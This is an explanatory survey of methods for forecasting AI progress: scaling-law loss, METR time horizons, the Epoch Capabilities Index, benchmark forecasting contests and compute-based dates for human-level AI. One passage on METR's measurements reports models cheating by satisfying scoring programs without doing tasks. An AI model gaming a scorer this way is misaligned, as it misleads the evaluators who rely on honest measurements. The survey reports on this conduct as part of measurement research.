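The error of 1.99 points is small partly because most of the models had a billion parameters or fewer, and their scores didn't change much during training. On the ten listed benchmarks, always guessing a task's average score in the training data would have missed by only 2 to 9 points. The network's improvement over that simple guess also depended heavily on the task. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the network's error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for the guess. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage,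 it was 0.5, compared with 6.6.

### Reading expert solutions

A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the next step of a correct solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* to get information about models whose scores are all close to zero. They gave each model a worked solution and recorded how well it predicted each token. They combined statistics such as how often the correct token was among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on rare tokens or on places where the model was unsure.

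Patel and colleagues tested this on 18 models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They used four of the benchmarks to choose the combination of statistics, then used that combination to rank the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 would be no relationship. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave an average of 0.36.

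Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had the same abilities, which seems to contradict this result, but they compared models trained on the same data with the same design. The 18 models came from different developers and had gone through different kinds of further training. Loss is a fairly good guide to task scores when models are built and trained in the same way. It is usually a bad guide to what next year's models will do, because developers keep changing how they build and train them.

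The same statistics also improved forecasts of a single training run. Patel and colleagues roughly halved the error of existing methods when extrapolating to 18 times the compute. The method needs good solutions, which exist for most benchmarks but not for unsolved problems.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Two developers can start from the same model and end up with very different scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below for a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the typical score. This "capability boundary" is roughly what a skilled developer can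 achieve.

One study used about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to estimate a boundary that 98% of models should score below at a given amount of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The study then fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many new models scored above the boundary in the earliest check, and the boundary kept rising.

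This test is less demanding than it looks. If the share of models below the line can be as low as 96%, up to twice as many as intended may have scored above it. A boundary that ignored compute and gave every model the same limit had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve. Zhang and colleagues also tested new models only within the range of compute they had already seen, so the results don't show how much ten times more compute would improve scores.

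The table shows how far each method has extrapolated in published tests. The last column converts the increase in compute into years, assuming compute grows 5x a year.

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Equivalent at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss | at least 10,000x | 5.7 years |
| GPT-4's pass rates in programming | at least 1,000x | 4.3 years |
| Scores from Patel and colleagues' statistics | 18x | 1.8 years |
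| Scores from Hu and colleagues' network | 5x | 1 year |
| Zhang and colleagues' boundaries | none | tested three months ahead |

The years are only a rough guide, because every forecast that involves an increase in compute assumes a fixed training recipe. A company can keep its recipe fixed for one run, but the industry's recipes change within a year. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the boundary was least stable for mathematics, which is also where post-training adds the most. On tests of knowledge, models with only pretraining were already close to the boundary.

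### OpenAI's record of its own loss

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how the loss of the leading companies' models had changed since GPT-4. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the company's own loss measurements back to GPT-3.5. The test data come from OpenAI's internal code, as in the GPT-4 forecast.

The figures are for log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it, using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". If that probability is 40%, the result is 0.92. The average of these results over all the tokens in the test is the log-perplexity, and raising e to that power gives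 the perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier line at the end of 2025 would have expected almost no change in 2026. The later line covers less than ten months, so its slope is far less certain than the fact that the loss began to fall faster.

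This was a clear break in the trend over time, but not necessarily in the scaling law, which relates loss to compute and data rather than to dates. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that publicly known events could largely explain the bend. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity at once.

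OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI systems doing research, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the points lay on one smooth curve, growth in compute alone could explain the bend, but if the 2026 models fell below it, better methods must have contributed.

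The measurements may also exaggerate the bend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01. An uncorrected change would hide real progress after GPT-4 and make the flat stretch look flatter. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape is an artefact of measurement. The blogger doubts this, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its test data are limited.

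Raising the share of code in a model's training data could lower its loss on code without making it better at anything else. Conversely, OpenAI notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were worse at predicting code than their general abilities would suggest, because of their training data.

### Loss as a measure of pace

Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity, together with other measurements, to set common limits on AI development. They would promise not to train a model past a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. He argues for perplexity because the benchmarks that separated GPT-2 from GPT-3 were mostly saturated by the time of GPT-4, while perplexity still distinguishes one generation of models from the next.

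Much of the progress between 2023 and 2025 did not show up in loss, however. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other post-training. OpenAI lists this limitation among the weaknesses of its proposal. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable but doesn't lower its perplexity.

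Jared Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more cautious about using loss as a limit, and thinks a complete system would have to make up for its drawbacks. The two companies' curves are hard to compare because developers use different test data and mixtures of training data.

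OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what they will be. He says it also wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said in a remark quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the chart.

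Even the date is hard to forecast. The loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the rate since February 2026, and 2.7 years at the earlier rate. How big an improvement this would be is also uncertain, because nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. The fall would remove 23% of the error that better models could still eliminate if the irreducible loss is 0.50, and 55% if it is 0.65.

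## Time horizons, capability indices and benchmark forecasts

A developer can forecast a model's loss, but users want to know what the model can do. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) each summarize a model's capabilities in a single number that can be plotted against time. Both measures have risen fairly steadily, although the rise sped up around 2024. Forecasts of scores on single benchmarks have been much less reliable, and most were too low.

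### How METR fits a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to models. Most of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve:

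ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time t, and β describes how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1. Its odds of success then halve each time the task length doubles, so it completes half of two-hour tasks, a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. It completes 80% of 30-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

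The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knew the code might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

A model's time horizon also does not show which tasks it can do. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at the time as 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR tested it on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

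METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Featured Research* reports generally similar rates on nine benchmarks in other fields, including mathematics, robotics and self-driving. But the horizons themselves differ greatly between fields, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

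### Seven months or three

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated the series with more tasks. After the update, the doubling time depended heavily on where the trend line started. The last column of the table projects each rate forward from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
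| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 124 hours |

Some of this speedup came from the new tasks. With the old ones, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it has no rigid rule for choosing them.

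The newest models' time horizons depend most on the longest tasks, which have the weakest data. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured how long people took for only five and estimated the rest.

In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At the 89-day rate, a 20% reduction equals about one month of progress. Random error is a much bigger problem. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left too few failures to show where its limit was. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

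The range widens further when models cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. In June METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, of about 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest is about 25 times the lowest. A horizon would take 13 months to grow that much at the 89-day rate, and two and a half years at the older rate. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

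The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same idea to hacking tasks. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI reported results above its earlier trend. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, close to METR's own rate since 2023.

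### Forecasts of the horizon itself

The time horizon metric is less than two years old, so few forecasts of it can be checked. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher from early 2026, notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher already thought their own forecasts from a month earlier were much too conservative. If METR's figure of 12 hours for February was about right, the horizon had more than doubled in under three months.

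Others expected growth in time horizons to slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of all compute spending and could no longer grow so fast. That forecast can't be scored yet because METR's test ran out of hard tasks before it could show whether growth had slowed.

One prediction did get a fair test. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used the ECI to estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos would have an 80% horizon of around six hours. METR later measured about four. At a doubling time of 131 days, that overestimate equals about two and a half months of progress.

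### Work that a program can't score

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too artificial to provide much evidence about real work. A program has to be able to score them, no other agents are involved, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also objects that METR took its human completion times from a small and unrepresentative group of people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is far too low for most jobs.

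These objections apply to the level of the horizon more than to its growth. If real work were always ten times as hard as METR's tasks, the horizon for real work would be shorter but would double just as often. OpenAI published figures in late 2026 that help to show whether the gap stays constant.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents completed its researchers' tasks. On tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

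METR's curve can turn these rates into rough horizons. Drawn through the middle of the two ranges, it gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because success on long tasks improved enough to flatten the curve. The 80% figures are less certain, since they lie far below the shortest task in the calculation. Still, the same data can show fast growth or almost none, depending on how reliable a user needs the model to be.

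In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times as high. METR had estimated that an expert in a particular field might work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people it timed. That could narrow the gap to three or four times, but Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

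METR has since added longer tasks and tasks that require judgement, and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work, since METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends in this area to remain hard to establish.

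METR is also trying a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget up to which an AI agent can make an improvement more cheaply than people can. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while the newer Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. This measure doesn't run out of hard tasks, but so far it covers only one project.

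### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI avoids saturation by replacing old benchmarks with harder ones while keeping every model on one scale. This requires estimating how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is at the same time. Examiners have the same problem when they compare pupils who sat different papers, and they solve it with item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics:

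expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability. For each question or benchmark, D is the difficulty and a is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150. The rows are one year apart if the index rises by 14 points a year.

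| ECI of the best model | Score with a slope of 0.1 | Score with a slope of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 136 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 164 | 80% | 98.5% |
| 178 | 94% | almost 100% |

The index rises in a straight line throughout, but one benchmark takes many years to saturate, while models go from nearly useless on the other to nearly solving it in two years.

On Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Extending the slower trend for two years from September 2024 would have produced a forecast about 16 points too low. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, which would make the predicted horizon about nine times too short.

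Under this rule, a rise of 14 points a year would double the horizon every 130 days, which almost exactly matches METR's figure since 2023. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on programming, which developers train their models hard to do.

The index has risen at a steady rate since the break in 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5 scored 150, a rise of about 15 points a year.

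Epoch AI also tested which of eight types of curve would have best predicted progress on the ECI, METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted each curve to data up to a given date, forecast the following months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. On every measure except WeirdML, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

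A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the winning method, because nobody outside the companies knew that reasoning models were coming or how much they would help. The backtest shows that the series is regular before and after the break, but not that anyone could have predicted the break.

Capability growth may also have sped up inside Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

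Much of this depends on models the public can't use. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, and that adding the internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Some of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the industry-wide ECI shows no similar change.

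### Contests to predict benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
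|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The forecasters had expected the MATH score to pass 50% in 2025. Google's Minerva passed it three years early, after extra training on mathematical text and with a method that made it write out its steps. In 2021, Steinhardt had thought that even the forecasters were too optimistic. But the forecasters overestimated how well models would resist deliberately altered images.

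MATH was new and models had barely begun to score on it. There was almost no trend to extend, so this was not a failure of extrapolation in the usual sense.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament, in which it asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) about several milestones. In 2025 it compared their answers with what had happened. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

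| Milestone | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Every outcome in the table came sooner than either group thought likely. The four questions are closely related, so these errors are closer to one large mistake about language models than to four separate ones. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, and in 2026 it wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

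Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose even faster. Epoch AI released this set of research-level mathematics problems in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 of the original 50 in Tier 4. OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems. Progress would still be fast after any plausible correction for these issues.

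A forecaster with an excellent ECI trend could still have missed this, because the score predicted by the index formula also depends on the benchmark's slope. Suppose someone in July 2025 knew that the best score was 5% and that the ECI would rise by 14 points a year, or about 16 points over fourteen months. The predicted score would then be 21% with a slope of 0.1, 58% with a slope of 0.2, and 97% with a slope of 0.4. When nearly every model scores close to zero, there is very little data for estimating the slope.

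### Research mathematics

Research problems, unlike benchmark problems, have no answers that anyone already knows, so they test forecasts of a more important ability. It also matters who has checked the results.

Expectations before 2026 were mostly modest. In November 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that AI would be unable to solve the hardest problems in the original FrontierMath for at least several years. In 2025 the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. A constant chance of about 6% a year gives a 60% chance over 15 years.

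Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. These figures show that mathematicians found AI useful, but preprints have not yet been peer reviewed.

In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In September it had claimed a result from the same model on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of another Millennium Prize Problem. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

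The largest claim is about the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the seven problems and a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. In late November, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved it. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

A Lean proof is much stronger evidence than a developer's word, because anyone with the file can run the checker. The checker verifies that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. A commentator's report of Anthropic's own work is not independent confirmation.

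The independently confirmed results are less dramatic. The Olympiad's own graders awarded Google DeepMind's model a gold-medal score in 2025, and Epoch AI scored the models on FrontierMath Tier 4 against known answers. These two results show that the superforecasters of 2022 were far too pessimistic. They also show that Tao's guess was too cautious if it also covers Tier 4, which is harder than the problems he had seen. If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis holds up, the event that the panel gave a 60% chance of happening by 2040 will have happened about a year after the forecast. The forecast doesn't rule that out, but the experts did not expect it so soon.

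### Why an average is steadier than its parts

Suppose that each benchmark's gain in a year differs from the common trend by about 20 percentage points, up or down, and that these differences are independent. The average gain across 25 benchmarks will then differ from the trend by only about 20/√25, or 4 points, because the differences mostly cancel.

In practice the differences are not independent, because one new method can raise many scores at once. If the correlation between any two differences is 0.25, the average of the same 25 benchmarks will be off by about 10.6 points, and adding more benchmarks hardly reduces the error. Reasoning models, for example, improved results in mathematics and programming together, so they changed the trend in the ECI as well as in its component benchmarks.

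Averaging also hides which benchmarks improved. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) lists gains during 2025 that one index would combine into a single step. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25%. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to 25%, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 75% to 85%. The index formula uses odds, which rose by factors of 6.3, 3 and 1.9 on these three benchmarks.

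The leading models differ in the same way. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI in September 2026, at 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A company that used the overall index to choose a model for writing software would therefore have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

Differences between tasks within one job can be larger still. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. This limits automation of the whole process, because people still have to launch the runs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

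The history of one benchmark also doesn't show when models will improve at other tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of speech recognition, where a forecaster in 2013 could have extended the scores to 2015 with some success. Nothing in those scores suggested that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. By 2018 models were beating people on a reading comprehension test, but they were still useless for most work that involved reading.

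## Dates for human-level AI derived from computing power

Since the 1970s, forecasters have turned trends in computing power into dates for human-level AI. They estimate how much computation human-level ability requires, usually from the brain, and extrapolate how much people will be able to afford. The forecast date is when the affordable amount reaches the required amount:

years to wait = ln(required / available) / ln(yearly growth factor)

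The growth factor comes from a measured trend, but forecasters could not measure the requirement, because nobody had built a human-level machine when they made these forecasts. Genewein and colleagues similarly consider growth in compute fairly tractable to forecast, but find it hard to determine how compute will translate into capabilities.

### Moravec's retina

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts how Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, revised his estimate several times. In the early 1970s he estimated that a brain performs about 10¹² switching operations a second, a million times what AI researchers' computers could do. His essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from the late 1970s, argued that engineers could close this gap in ten years and that machines might match humans "perhaps by the next decade".

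In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He extrapolated from the retina, whose function biologists understood fairly well. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) repeated the calculation. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected home computers to reach this speed before 2030.

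He checked the figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By his count, its chess chips did the work of a general computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that share, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

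Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain rose a hundredfold between the 1970s and 1998, but his date for human-level AI moved later mainly because he assumed a much smaller budget. He first imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, and later a $1,000 computer. In 1974 he had found that transistor prices fell 100x a decade. At that rate, the price of the same computing power takes 30 years to fall from $1 billion to $1,000, while the hundredfold higher estimate adds only ten years.

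His hardware forecasts did well. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second, six years ahead of his deadline. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists AI and graphics chips on sale in 2023 that offered between 5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per $1,000, close to the 1998 target for $1,000 machines. This count is generous because it leaves out the rest of the computer, uses low-precision arithmetic, and takes peak speeds that programs rarely reach.

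Moravec's forecasts of ability are harder to score. His forecast from the 1970s failed, and readers still disagree about whether his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, gave a date for intelligent machines or only for the hardware they would need. By 1998 he expected the machines to arrive about 20 years after the hardware, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

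### Kurzweil's $1,000 computer

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated the human brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. In his Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he used the same figure and predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed around 2020 and that people would largely master "the software for intelligence" by 2029.

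By 2005 Kurzweil had halved his estimate of the computing power required. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, predicts that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2023. He believed computing per dollar doubled every year, so halving the requirement should have made the date a year earlier. Instead the date became three years later, which means his hardware projection had slipped by about four years.

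The table scores the hardware forecasts of both men, taking 8 × 10¹³ operations a second per $1,000 as typical of 2023.

| Forecast | Operations a second | Price | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | Before 2010 | Reached in 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | By 2030 | Passed by 2023 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | Before 2030 | Nearly reached in 2023 |
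| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | Around 2020 | 250x short in 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | Around 2023 | 125x short in 2023 |

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* finds that operations per dollar double every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. At that rate, hardware would reach Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ around 2037. The rate depends on the type of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) finds that a tenfold fall in price took about 17 years for ordinary single-precision operations, but five for a type of low-precision operation suited to neural networks.

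Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge can't tell it from a person in conversation. If a machine passes by then, his date will have been right even though his hardware forecast was off by a factor of 100. He and Moravec both forecast when one person could afford as much computing power as a brain has. Companies instead spent hundreds of millions of dollars to train one model and then ran copies of it for millions of users. Moravec had described a similar arrangement in 1998, with big factory computers training programs for "myriads" of robots, but he didn't use it to calculate his date.

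Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045 for a technological singularity, depends even more on an arbitrary threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then add 10²⁶ calculations a second, as much as all human brains together. Kurzweil didn't think this would be disruptive enough, so he set the date at the point when a year's production would be a billion times larger. AI Impacts can find no reason for choosing a billion. The trend is also doubtful, since the computing power $1,000 buys would have to grow a billionfold by the mid-2040s, doubling every five or six months.

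### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed forecast of this type. She wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As she explained on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), her proxy was the date when someone could afford to train a single model capable of this. She therefore estimated the total compute needed for training, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had used the speed at which a brain computes.

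Cotra made six estimates of the computation required, each based on a "biological anchor". The anchors range from the computation a human brain does while growing up to all the computation nervous systems did during evolution, and their central values run from roughly 10²⁹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Some of the anchors in between depend on how far ahead the model must learn to plan, which could be seconds or years.

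For the amount available, she multiplied three trends. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives her assumptions:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest training run rises to as much as 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- The compute needed for a fixed result halves every two to three years through better algorithms.

All three curves eventually flatten. Her median date was about 2050.

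Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relies on a report card that John Crox compiled in 2025 for a later version of the model. Crox found that Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices, though she had ignored that training runs would get longer. Her main mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected efficiency to improve about 1.3x a year, while Crox's figure, from Epoch AI, is 3x. Effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of the predicted 3.6x.

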